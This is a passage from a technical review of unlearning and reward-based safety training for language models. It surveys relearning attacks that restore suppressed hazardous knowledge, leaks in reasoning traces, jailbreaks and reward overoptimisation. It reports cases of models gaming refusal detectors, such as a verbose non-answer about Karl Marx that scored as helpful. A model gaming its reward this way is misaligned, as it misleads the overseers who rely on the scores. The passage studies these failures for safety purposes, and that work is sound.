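| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 |
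| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 |

After RMU, both models answered only slightly better than chance, but between a fifth and a third of their traces still contained relevant information. Some of these leaks may be harmless background knowledge. In one example, however, the trace indicated that the correct option was likely, but the final answer was wrong. Simpler remedies hardly helped. Forcing the Llama model to start with an empty reasoning section left 18.9 percent of traces leaking, and penalising words such as "wait" left 19.6 percent.

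R²MU removed nearly all the leaks, but its final answers were no less accurate than RMU's. It is also unclear whether the new traces are sensible reasoning without the hazardous facts or just broken text. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that reasoning collapsed on 95 to 100 percent of questions about forgotten material, apparently under R²MU, with the model often failing to produce a complete and coherent trace. Wang and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

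*REDaCT* also cites an earlier benchmark, R-TOFU, in which models stated the supposedly forgotten facts in their reasoning and then gave evasive answers. The chemistry developer's classifier should therefore read the reasoning as well as the answer. But the reasoning is also text, so clean reasoning is limited as evidence in the same way as a clean answer.

### Further training

The most demanding test is usually to train the unlearned model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. The best version trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the others, so that the new training data doesn't contain the answers. It also needs a comparison with a model that never learned any of the facts and gets the same extra training, since learning some of the facts can make the rest easier to guess.

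*Erase or Hide?* (2025) used the first part of this design. It applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and DPO, then trained the models on 10 or 30 percent of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Much of the forgotten knowledge returned, and in most of the models some returned even after training on harmless data. DPO is relevant here because, like RLHF, it learns from preferences.

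One explanation for the fragility, which the cyber-defence survey gives for NPO, is that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow dip of the loss. A small move in almost any direction can then undo it. Methods designed with this in mind have done much better:

- *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained its unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000.
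- *RepSelect* (2026) found that neither rounding the weights nor training on harmless documents raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 points. Training on hazardous material was the strongest attack on every method it compared.
- *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) retrained a vision-language model on 20 percent of the forgotten images, and accuracy on questions about the forgotten material rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent.

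These results suggest that lasting removal may be possible, at least when someone can specify what to remove. All three methods use labelled forget data.

The amount of accuracy a model recovers can be a misleading measure of how much knowledge remains. If one model rises from 25 to 45 percent and another from 40 to 50, the first has recovered more but still scores lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares the final accuracy of models that start with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten questions.

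The evidence conflicts on whether training on unrelated data restores forgotten knowledge. The cyber-defence survey reports that as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU-treated model's hazardous abilities, whereas *Beyond Forgetting* found that irrelevant data restored nothing. The models and methods differ, which may explain the conflict. Another possible reason is that data unrelated in topic can still resemble the forgotten material in form.

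### Why harmless text can restore forgotten facts

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conclusion of an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that harmless text restores forgotten content mainly when it is on the same topic. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so models trained for longer on some sets than on others. When Yoon and colleagues allowed every set the same number of training steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the novels. However, the score measured word overlap with the original answers, so part of the recovery could be ordinary phrasing rather than facts.

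Their main experiment has a stricter measure. They took a Llama-2 model trained on TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them, using one of three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB). In the test, the model had to give an author's full name from details such as a birthplace and date of birth, and only the exact name counted as recovery. They then trained the unlearned models on one of two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second covered the full names of different authors, with questions worded much like the test.

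They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of the sentence. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

Training on the second set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, while a few steps on the second brought names back. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but training on the second set restored them completely. The second set didn't contain the missing names, so this is strong evidence that they were suppressed rather than erased. Training on the first set restored fewer names even though it contained them, sometimes together with the birthplace.

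Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and keywords (the name itself). Unlearning made the template much less likely but affected the name less. Training on the same kind of sentence restored the template and, with it, the name. In the unlearned models, the second set also produced hidden representations and weight updates closer to those of the test questions.

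The explanation is convincing for TOFU, where the questions are very repetitive. It is weaker for BLUR, whose sets all had similarities between 0.18 and 0.23. Latin filler scored as slightly more similar to the Harry Potter questions than English text about wizards did, so counting character edits seems a crude way to compare sentence structure.

To fix this, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions before unlearning. The average similarity between the second set and the forget questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22, and no names returned after 50 steps of unlearning. The model also forgot in fewer steps, which did less damage. Its answers about the other 190 authors had an overlap score of 0.41, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing.

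They also found that safety training such as DPO was far more vulnerable to this kind of relearning than the unlearning methods, which they attributed to DPO teaching the model to refuse instead of removing the knowledge. For the chemistry developer, this suggests varying the form of the training prompts. It also means that a customer who trained the released model on harmless laboratory procedures might accidentally restore its knowledge of dangerous ones.

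### Toxic language and dangerous knowledge

Much of what researchers know about how preference training changes models internally comes from studies of toxic language. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that DPO only bypasses a model's toxic vectors. To check this, they made the trained model respond more strongly to just seven of them. Its toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and its text remained just as fluent.

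Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a group that included Lee, later revised the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four models without DPO training, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to the level it had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by bypassing these neurons, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop due to toxic neurons |
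|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the rest moved it closer, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues reproduced only the helpful shifts, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. Leaving out the neurons that worked in the opposite direction helps explain this result.

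The revised account of how DPO works gives no reason to think that DPO removes the capability. The vectors that the neurons write were almost identical before and after training, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. If anything, removal is harder to check under this account, because a developer can't inspect a short list of toxic components.

These findings may not apply to knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently, so unlearning them requires different objectives. For knowledge, they used a version of RMU that compares the directions of representations but not their lengths. The same objective reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent. They then trained toxicity probes at several layers and pushed the representations of toxic text to be perpendicular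 to the probe directions at nine layers. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity directions at different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so no single direction captures toxicity throughout the model. Atil and colleagues did not measure this for dangerous knowledge. They based their claim that toxicity and dangerous knowledge differ on earlier studies of factual recall and on the failure of the first objective, which might have failed partly for other reasons, such as acting on too few layers. They also scored the models only on benchmarks and did not try to recover the dangerous knowledge.

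Reinforcement learning only adjusts one number in the method, the weight $\alpha$ on preserving other abilities, to lower the total loss. This is an odd criterion, because the preservation loss is never negative, so a smaller $\alpha$ lowers the total even if the model doesn't change. In the knowledge tests, the method had the best combined score for forgetting and usefulness on three of four models, but it scored zero on Llama, which implies that general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

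Success at reducing toxicity with a reward is weak evidence that a similar reward would remove hazardous chemistry knowledge. A model can stop being toxic by changing its wording, but a hazardous fact is still hazardous when worded politely. Atil and colleagues cite evidence that the places where a model stores facts stay largely the same through post-training, while the directions involved in refusing change substantially. If training on a safety classifier follows this pattern, it will mostly teach the model to refuse.

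### Recovery tests after reinforcement learning

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of invention, comes closest to a recovery test of language models unlearned with GRPO. It made models forget one of 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them programming tasks that required it. The unlearning began with a warm start on refusals. After that, the reward was 1 if a judge model found that an answer was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. This reward resembles a safety classifier's verdict, but the judge and the training questions were specific to one named algorithm.

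The unlearned models could run code and received feedback on failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three hint levels. All figures are percentages except those in the last row.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged to reveal nothing | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| Trials solved, no hint | 30.1 | 6.6 | 35.2 |
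| Trials solved, general hint | 38.8 | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| Trials solved, step-by-step hint | 72.5 | 46.6 | 73.2 |
| Algorithms recovered without hints, out of 20 | 10 | 6 | 11 |

The contrast is sharpest for Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The judge found no information about it in any of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers or reasoning traces, but the model solved 96 percent of the trials. A model can therefore appear to have completely forgotten an algorithm when questioned about it and still be able to write it.

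This doesn't prove that the model had kept the algorithm, because Kadane's is simple enough to reinvent. Nine algorithms, mostly harder ones, never came back without hints in any of the three models, but that doesn't prove the knowledge was gone. When Zhao and colleagues blocked the original models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing any weights, the success rate fell by 23 points on average. Some of the failures after unlearning may likewise come from losing a cue rather than the knowledge. The training questions also covered only explanations of the algorithms, so the reward never discouraged the model from using the algorithms in programming tasks. Zhao and colleagues accept that unlearning may have left some knowledge behind, and treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent.

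The other methods that train a model's weights on a reward have faced these tests:

| Method | Tests on text or images | Tests that go further |
|---|---|---|
| Quark | Prompts that provoke toxic text | – |
| RULE | Direct questions and attacks | Further training on text about the person |
| RULE with replay, KARU | Direct questions and attacks | – |
| PURGE | Direct questions and attacks | Membership inference |
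| HFRU | Reworded and yes-or-no questions | Reconstructed images, further training |
| ASRU | Reworded questions and attacks | Plots of activations |
| CRAFT | Harmful requests, attacks and reasoning traces | Plots of activations |

Of these methods, only RULE and HFRU have faced further training, and neither result was conclusive.

No 2026 study appears to take a language model unlearned with GRPO, train it on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest. Nor does any study appear to have trained a new probe to look for the forgotten facts in such a model's activations. For most of these methods, the evidence is scores on prompts, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which tested GRPO on RWKU, warns that a better score can come from a new shortcut. The closest available results are for DPO, and they suggest that the knowledge would come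 back.

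## What is lost when nobody has stated what to remove

Recovery tests start from a fact that somebody wanted to remove. Zhao and colleagues could check whether a model still knew Kadane's algorithm because they had chosen it as the target. A developer who trains a model on a safety classifier's score has not chosen a target, so finding out what the model has lost is as hard as finding out what it has kept.

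Without a forget set, the classifier determines what training targets, because training discourages any answer that the classifier scores low. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer, the model learns to avoid that answer and may lose the knowledge behind it. Training can also reinforce a dangerous answer that the classifier misses. Afterwards, the developer can't list what the model has lost. With a forget set and a retain set, the developer could ask the model the same questions before and after training and compare the answers. The classifier's score can't replace that comparison, because it also rises when the model stops giving a harmless answer that was wrongly flagged.

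### One fact with two uses

The risk is greatest for facts that have both harmful and beneficial uses. Warfarin, for example, stops the body from recycling vitamin K, which the liver needs to make the proteins that clot blood. This effect kills rats and can harm people, but it is also why doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent strokes and why they treat an overdose with vitamin K.

Suppose a nurse asks what warfarin does to a child who has swallowed rat poison, and how to treat the child. The chemistry developer's model usually explains both, and sometimes only recommends calling a poison centre. The classifier gives the explanation a score of 0.4 because it describes how a poison works. With $\beta = 0.2$, the earlier formula for the best policy gives these probabilities:

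| Answer | Old probability | Classifier score | Old probability × exp(score/0.2) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the effect and names vitamin K | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.91 | 17% |
| Recommends calling a poison centre | 0.2 | 1 | 29.68 | 83% |

The calculation assumes that training can adjust this one answer freely. Suppose instead that training can only keep the fact or erase it. If the model keeps the fact, the expected reward on the nurse's question is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, with no KL penalty. If the model loses the fact, it always recommends the poison centre, which earns 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.2 × ln 5 (about 0.32), or 0.68. Erasure therefore scores higher on this question, even before counting questions from poisoners. Keeping the fact would score higher only if the classifier scored the explanation above about 0.6. At 0.9, for example, the expected reward would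 be 0.92. A safety classifier does not reward knowledge, so only the KL penalty discourages erasing the fact.

A perfect classifier would prevent this loss, but the two goals would still conflict. A model that can explain to a nurse why vitamin K works still stores the fact, so a recovery test would find it, and a poisoner could pose as a nurse. The developer has to either give up the medical answer or keep the fact and suppress some of its uses. A written list of targets would make this choice visible, because a toxicologist who saw warfarin on the list could object. With a reward, the classifier's scores and the mix of training prompts determine the outcome, and nobody chooses it deliberately.

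Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pristine Models* that an image is rarely entirely unsafe. A photograph of a firearm can also teach an image generator about lighting, shadows and camera angles. A judge that gives the whole photograph one score can't separate the unsafe content from the useful content, and a classifier that gives a whole text answer one score has the same problem.

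### Biases in the judge

A judge's errors can also fall more heavily on some people than on others. An early demonstration came from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, a different group from the one that developed KARU. They applied four ways of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 medium:

- fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, in the hope that the model would forget toxic language
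- PPLM, which edits the model's hidden states as it writes, using the gradient of a toxicity classifier
- GeDi, which combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model
- filtering, which samples ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic

All four methods depend, directly or through a classifier, on online comments that people labelled as toxic or not, though none needs a list of forbidden phrases. PPLM is also a precursor of the controllers described earlier, since RE-Control edits hidden states in much the same way.

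Xu and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. They compared tweets in White-Aligned English, tweets in African-American English, and tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They used only tweets that Perspective API, the toxicity scorer later used in Quark, had rated non-toxic. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned English tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions.

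Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African-American English and White-Aligned English. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 under the strongest GeDi setting. People who compared the models' continuations also noticed the difference between dialects, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject when prompted in African-American English.

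Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. The people who labelled the comments often mistook African-American English for toxic language because they were unfamiliar with it. Many toxic comments are also attacks on minorities, so words for these groups appear more often in toxic text. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, and the language model then learns to avoid both. Microsoft's chatbot Zo could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

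GPT-2 medium is small and old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. But the problem comes from the labels rather than the model's size, and newer methods still rely on similar classifiers. BRT-Align, a 2025 controller that intervenes only when it predicts harm, learned from a classifier trained on tweets. A chemistry classifier could develop a similar bias. If most of the training examples that mention overdoses are dangerous, the classifier may penalise answers to nurses and worried parents. The developer would probably not notice without testing answers to these users separately.

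### Training too long against an imperfect judge

Even a fairly accurate judge becomes a worse guide as training continues. Beyond some point, its score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure falls, a problem usually called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

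The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the original model, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gold score returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. Since $d$ is a square root, the KL divergence at that point is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. A model that has drifted this far is no better than the original by the gold standard, although the small reward model rates it much higher.

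Simple noise explains only part of this. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent random noise of equal variance. If training selects answers that score 2 points above average, only about 1 point is real improvement. True quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must come from other errors, or from a different kind of noise.

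They also found that larger reward models and more data postponed or reduced the problem, but that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty did not make training any safer at a given distance from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. If the result holds more widely, the penalty would protect the warfarin fact only by also leaving more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

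*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) suggests that the problem extends to methods that learn directly from preferences, such as DPO, because the same curve fits them. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. In 2025, Ferrao and colleagues saw a related failure in their feature controller, which lowered its loss mainly through style features while the model's GSM8K score collapsed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimisation. A developer therefore can't look up how many labelled answers a classifier needs before it is safe to train against.

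The researchers could see the peak in these experiments because they had a gold standard. The chemistry developer sees only the classifier's score, which would keep rising after training should have stopped.

### Four rewards for the same task

The choice of reward can matter more than a benchmark reveals. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez used GRPO to make Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters forget ten famous people from RWKU, one at a time. They wanted the model to say something useful about the broader subject without revealing facts about the person. They compared four rewards:

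| Reward | How it scores an answer |
|---|---|
| Keyword | 1 if the answer contains none of PURGE's forbidden terms, otherwise 0 |
| Keyword, anti-refusal | 0 if the answer contains a forbidden term, otherwise 0.4 plus up to 0.6 for not sounding like a refusal |
| Rubric | 0 for a refusal or a leak, up to 1 for useful information on the broader subject |
| Refusal | The probability, according to a refusal detector, that the answer is a refusal |

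For the rubric reward, a language model scored each answer, given the person's name and the question. It gave partial marks, such as 0.1 for an answer that leaked nothing but was still about the person, and 0.4 for one that was not informative.

Each reward was tried on every model size and person, both with and without a warm start, for a total of 320 runs. The warm start used answers that moved to a neighbouring subject. Afterwards a different language model from the one behind the rubric examined each trained model's answers to 60 new questions about the person. It could apply several labels to the same answer. The original models revealed facts about the person in nearly every answer. With a warm start, the 7B models gave these results, as medians over the ten people:

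| Reward | Reveals facts about the person | Useful on the broader subject | Refuses or avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 50% | 96% | 18% |
| Keyword, anti-refusal | 37% | 98% | 46% |
| Rubric | 1.7% | 98% | 78% |
| Refusal | 6.7% | 9% | 95% |

With the keyword reward, the model learned to avoid certain words but still gave away facts in half of its answers. The rubric reward came closest to the intended behaviour. Its high figure in the last column includes answers that change the subject, which the rubric rewards, so it doesn't mean that the model usually refused.

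But "useful on the broader subject" is a low standard. In one training sample, the model was asked which martial art Bruce Lee had created. It wrote about taekwondo and karate films, with some doubtful details, and earned full marks. After rubric training, only 1.7 percent of the 3B model's answers directly helped with the question asked. That may be fine for a question about Bruce Lee, but an essay on the history of pharmacology would be little help to a nurse who needs an antidote.

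Some models learned to earn reward through the refusal detector's mistakes. Under the anti-refusal reward, a 1.5B model trained without a warm start answered a question about Karl Marx with several paragraphs about why its programming prevented it from discussing political figures, and the detector did not count this as a refusal. Under the refusal reward, a 7B model answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative." The detector counted this fragment of an answer as a refusal, so the 95 percent in the table includes more than plain refusals.

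The effect of a reward also depended on model size. With the keyword reward and a warm start, the 0.5B and 1.5B models refused or avoided almost every question, while the 7B model mostly answered and often leaked. Testing a reward on a small model could therefore mislead a developer about its effect on a large one.

RWKU's own scores missed most of these differences. In the table, which covers the 3B models with a warm start, the first two columns show the change from the original model in points out of 100:

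| Reward | RWKU forget score | RWKU neighbour score | Reveals facts about the person | Useful on the broader subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | −31.6 | −7.3 | 32.5% | 60% |
| Keyword, anti-refusal | −21.7 | −5.7 | 45% | 95% |
| Rubric | −21.8 | −10.0 | 1.7% | 98% |
| Refusal | −26.1 | −12.9 | 0% | 7% |

All four rewards improved the forget score. The keyword reward improved it most, even though about a third of the answers from the model trained with it still revealed facts. The models trained with the anti-refusal and rubric rewards had nearly the same forget score, but one leaked facts in 45 percent of its answers and the other in 1.7 percent. With the refusal reward, the 7B model's forget score fell by only 3.6 points, although its answers in the separate check leaked far less than before.

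Without a warm start, the rubric reward had no effect on the 7B model for any of the ten people. It had some effect for five people with the 0.5B model, two with the 1.5B model and one with the 3B model, though the 3B model still leaked in 98 percent of its answers for that person. The results also include no successful 7B run without a warm start for any other reward. The larger models seem to have given the facts so consistently that the answers in a group earned the same reward, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. In pilot runs with the keyword reward, sampling 16 or 32 answers instead of 8 did not help.

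The warm start removed little: the 7B model still leaked in 97.5 percent of its answers afterwards. Reinforcement learning achieved most of the removal, but only after the supervised examples had shown the model what a good alternative looked like. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric's success depends on this preparation. The developer therefore has to specify the replacement behaviour even when nobody specifies what to remove.

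The rubric reward also unintentionally lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of general trivia mostly unrelated to the ten people. Compared with the warm start alone, the median score fell at every model size: from 20 to 18 for the 0.5B model, 32 to 26 for the 1.5B, 17 to 13 for the 3B and 43 to 33 for the 7B. The 7B model's MMLU score stayed at 75, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the drop. Rewarding general answers may have made the models' answers less specific on every topic. Under the refusal reward, which favours short answers, the 7B model's TriviaQA score rose to 48, so the drop under the rubric reward may partly reflect a change of style rather than lost facts.

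These figures come from one training run per condition and each model's single most likely answer to every question, so random sampling might reveal more. The chemistry developer could still use a similar separate check. A judge not used in training could compare the model's answers before and after training on a broad sample of chemistry questions, and chemists could read the cases where the answers changed most. This would produce a partial list of losses after the fact, covering only the questions somebody thought to ask.

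### Marking the boundary or describing the target

Several remedies can limit these losses, but each requires someone to specify, in some form, what to remove. The simplest is to add boundary prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did for RULE. For warfarin, a toxicologist could pair a question about poisoning someone undetected with one about treating an accidental overdose. The reward would favour refusing the first and fully answering the second.

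This protects the medical answer, but the toxicologist has to know in advance which harmless questions are at risk, and those on any subject without boundary prompts remain unprotected. It also rules out removing the warfarin fact, because the model needs it to answer the overdose question. The model instead learns to distinguish questions by their purpose, which a user can misrepresent.

A short description of the target requires less work. Spohn, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *Align-then-Unlearn*, start from a phrase such as "Stephen King". A separate text encoder turns the phrase into a vector $e_{\text{target}}$ that represents its meaning. They attach a small network to the language model and train it to predict, from the model's hidden states, the vector $\hat e$ that the encoder would give to the next few words. Then they freeze this network and train the language model with the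 loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\hat e, e_{\text{target}}) - \tau\big)$$

When a network reading the hidden states predicts that the language model is about to write something close in meaning to "Stephen King", the loss pushes the hidden states away from that meaning until the similarity falls below the threshold $\tau$. The language model could satisfy this loss by keeping the information in a form that this particular network can't read. To make that harder, training alternates between the two. The network learns to read the changed hidden states, and then the language model trains against the updated network.

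They tested the method on 15 people from RWKU with Phi-3-Mini:

| Method | Direct questions | Attacks | Neighbours, questions | Neighbours, fill in the blank | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4 | 55.8 | 61.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.3 | 26.3 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 64.3 |
| Align-then-Unlearn | 15.3 | 25.9 | 52.3 | 41.5 | 64.5 |

Align-then-Unlearn removed about as much of the target knowledge as gradient ascent, but the model lost more related knowledge on the fill-in-the-blank questions. As with the rubric reward, MMLU scores did not reflect the damage. Spohn and colleagues recommend stopping training early. They expect this kind of loss to get worse with longer training, because a model that suppressed every trace of the target would also suppress signals that other concepts depend on.

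The method also needs more than a phrase. Its updates used a corpus of texts about each person, and a threshold tuned for one person worked less well for others. The right layer varied too. For Warren Buffett, the model still answered 54 percent of the questions correctly when the loss acted on layer 10, but only 12 percent with layer 20. The developer needs test questions about the target to find the right layer.

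A description would probably be even less precise for hazardous chemistry. A text encoder mostly captures what a passage is about, so it is likely to represent "how to make a toxic gas" and "how to avoid making a toxic gas" similarly. Text about poisoning someone with warfarin would be similarly hard to separate from text about treating warfarin poisoning.

### Removing or isolating material during training

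Another option is to keep dangerous material out of training, but someone must decide what counts as dangerous before training begins. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the decision came amid growing concern that autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

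Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. The predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent, and the released model solved 81 percent. The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the additional training would have added, or about a sixth.

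Much of the skill of finding and exploiting flaws probably comes from a general understanding of software, which Moonshot wanted to improve. This fits Bogen and colleagues' argument that a model can piece an ability together from whatever material remains. In addition, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so removing material from that training can't undo what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues had more success with biological threats, but they filtered the data before any training and targeted a narrower body of facts.

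Moonshot wanted only to avoid exceeding what freely available models could already do, a more modest aim than removal. Its released model did score below a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent according to Moonshot. Still, filtering the chemistry developer's training data by topic might reduce hazardous abilities only slightly if those abilities depend mainly on ordinary chemistry.

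Filtering also discards everything useful in the removed material. Sundara Rajan and colleagues try to avoid this by training an image generator on all the data while storing the unsafe concepts in a separate branch of the network, which they delete after training. A language model splits each caption in two. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared branch. The two branches have separate weights, and the network adds their outputs.

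In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and thick strokes appeared only in the unsafe digits. After they detached the unsafe branch, the model could draw a thick 4, which it had never seen, but did not draw a 9.

They then tested the method on CC12M, a large collection of captioned images from the web, with 11 restricted categories that covered about 38 percent of the images.

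| Training | Restricted concept appears when requested | Image quality (DPG-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 29.06% | 84.21 |
| Safe images only | 0.11% | 79.30 |
| All images, unsafe branch detached | 1.63% | 82.31 |

The detachable branch recovered about 60 percent of the quality lost to filtering, but produced restricted images slightly more often. The separation held up fairly well under attack. In a related experiment on ImageNet, two kinds of adversarial prompt produced unsafe concepts 33 and 23 percent of the time in the ordinary model, and 4 and 2 percent in the model with its branch removed. Adding the same branches after ordinary training, then retraining the model on all the data, worked less well. Removing the branch also gives protection that users can't switch off, as they could with a controller, because the developer doesn't have to publish the branch.

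Sundara Rajan and colleagues stress that the method requires people to know the unsafe concepts before training, and that it complements unlearning instead of replacing it. The method also depends on being able to split the caption. A rifle and the sand beneath it can go to separate branches, but the warfarin fact can't be divided into a harmful part and a medical part.

### Stating what to keep

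The opposite approach is to specify only what the model should retain. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, point out that nobody can list every harmful request or every way of disguising one. They choose a set of texts to keep, such as medical instructions and answers, and train the model to forget everything else. The loss is

$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{keep}}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

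where $p_\theta$ is the model. The first term applies to text that the model itself generates, which serves as a sample of what it knows. Minimising this term spreads the model's probability evenly over all possible tokens, so that its output becomes close to random. The second term is ordinary training on the texts to keep. When a prompt produces a nearly uniform output, a program replaces it with a fixed refusal.

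The method doesn't require a list of harms or even a safety classifier. It worked almost perfectly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The table shows two of the four models after they were trained to retain medical knowledge. All figures are percentages, and random guessing on MMLU would score 25.

| Model | Medical questions | Successful jailbreaks | GSM8K | MMLU |
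|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 36.7 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Exclusive Unlearning | 36.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 24.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, original | 50.6 | 29.2 | 71.3 | 44.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Exclusive Unlearning | 47.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 23.1 |

By comparison, gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples left the 7B model open to 42 percent of the jailbreaks, more than before training. Much of that increase probably came from the accompanying medical training, which on its own raised the rate to 46 percent. In the hidden states, jailbreak wording moved harmful requests towards ordinary ones and outside the region that gradient ascent had covered, which may explain why the listed examples were not enough.

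The model loses general ability. The 7B model went from solving 71 percent of school mathematics problems to solving almost none. Sasaki and colleagues accept this loss and recommend the method only for specialised applications, not general-purpose assistants. The chemistry developer, whose model has to answer students on many subjects, would have to collect examples from every subject.

The forgetting was also partly reversible. Further training on 400 ordinary instructions raised the success rate of attacks to about 40 percent, and Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them. A model can therefore lose most of its useful mathematical ability and still retain harmful knowledge that can be recovered.

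The method does not settle dual-use cases either. The model also kept answering general questions about health and biology, because their hidden states were close to those of the medical texts. A poisoning question in medical language would probably have similar hidden states, and a medical model has to keep the warfarin fact in any case.
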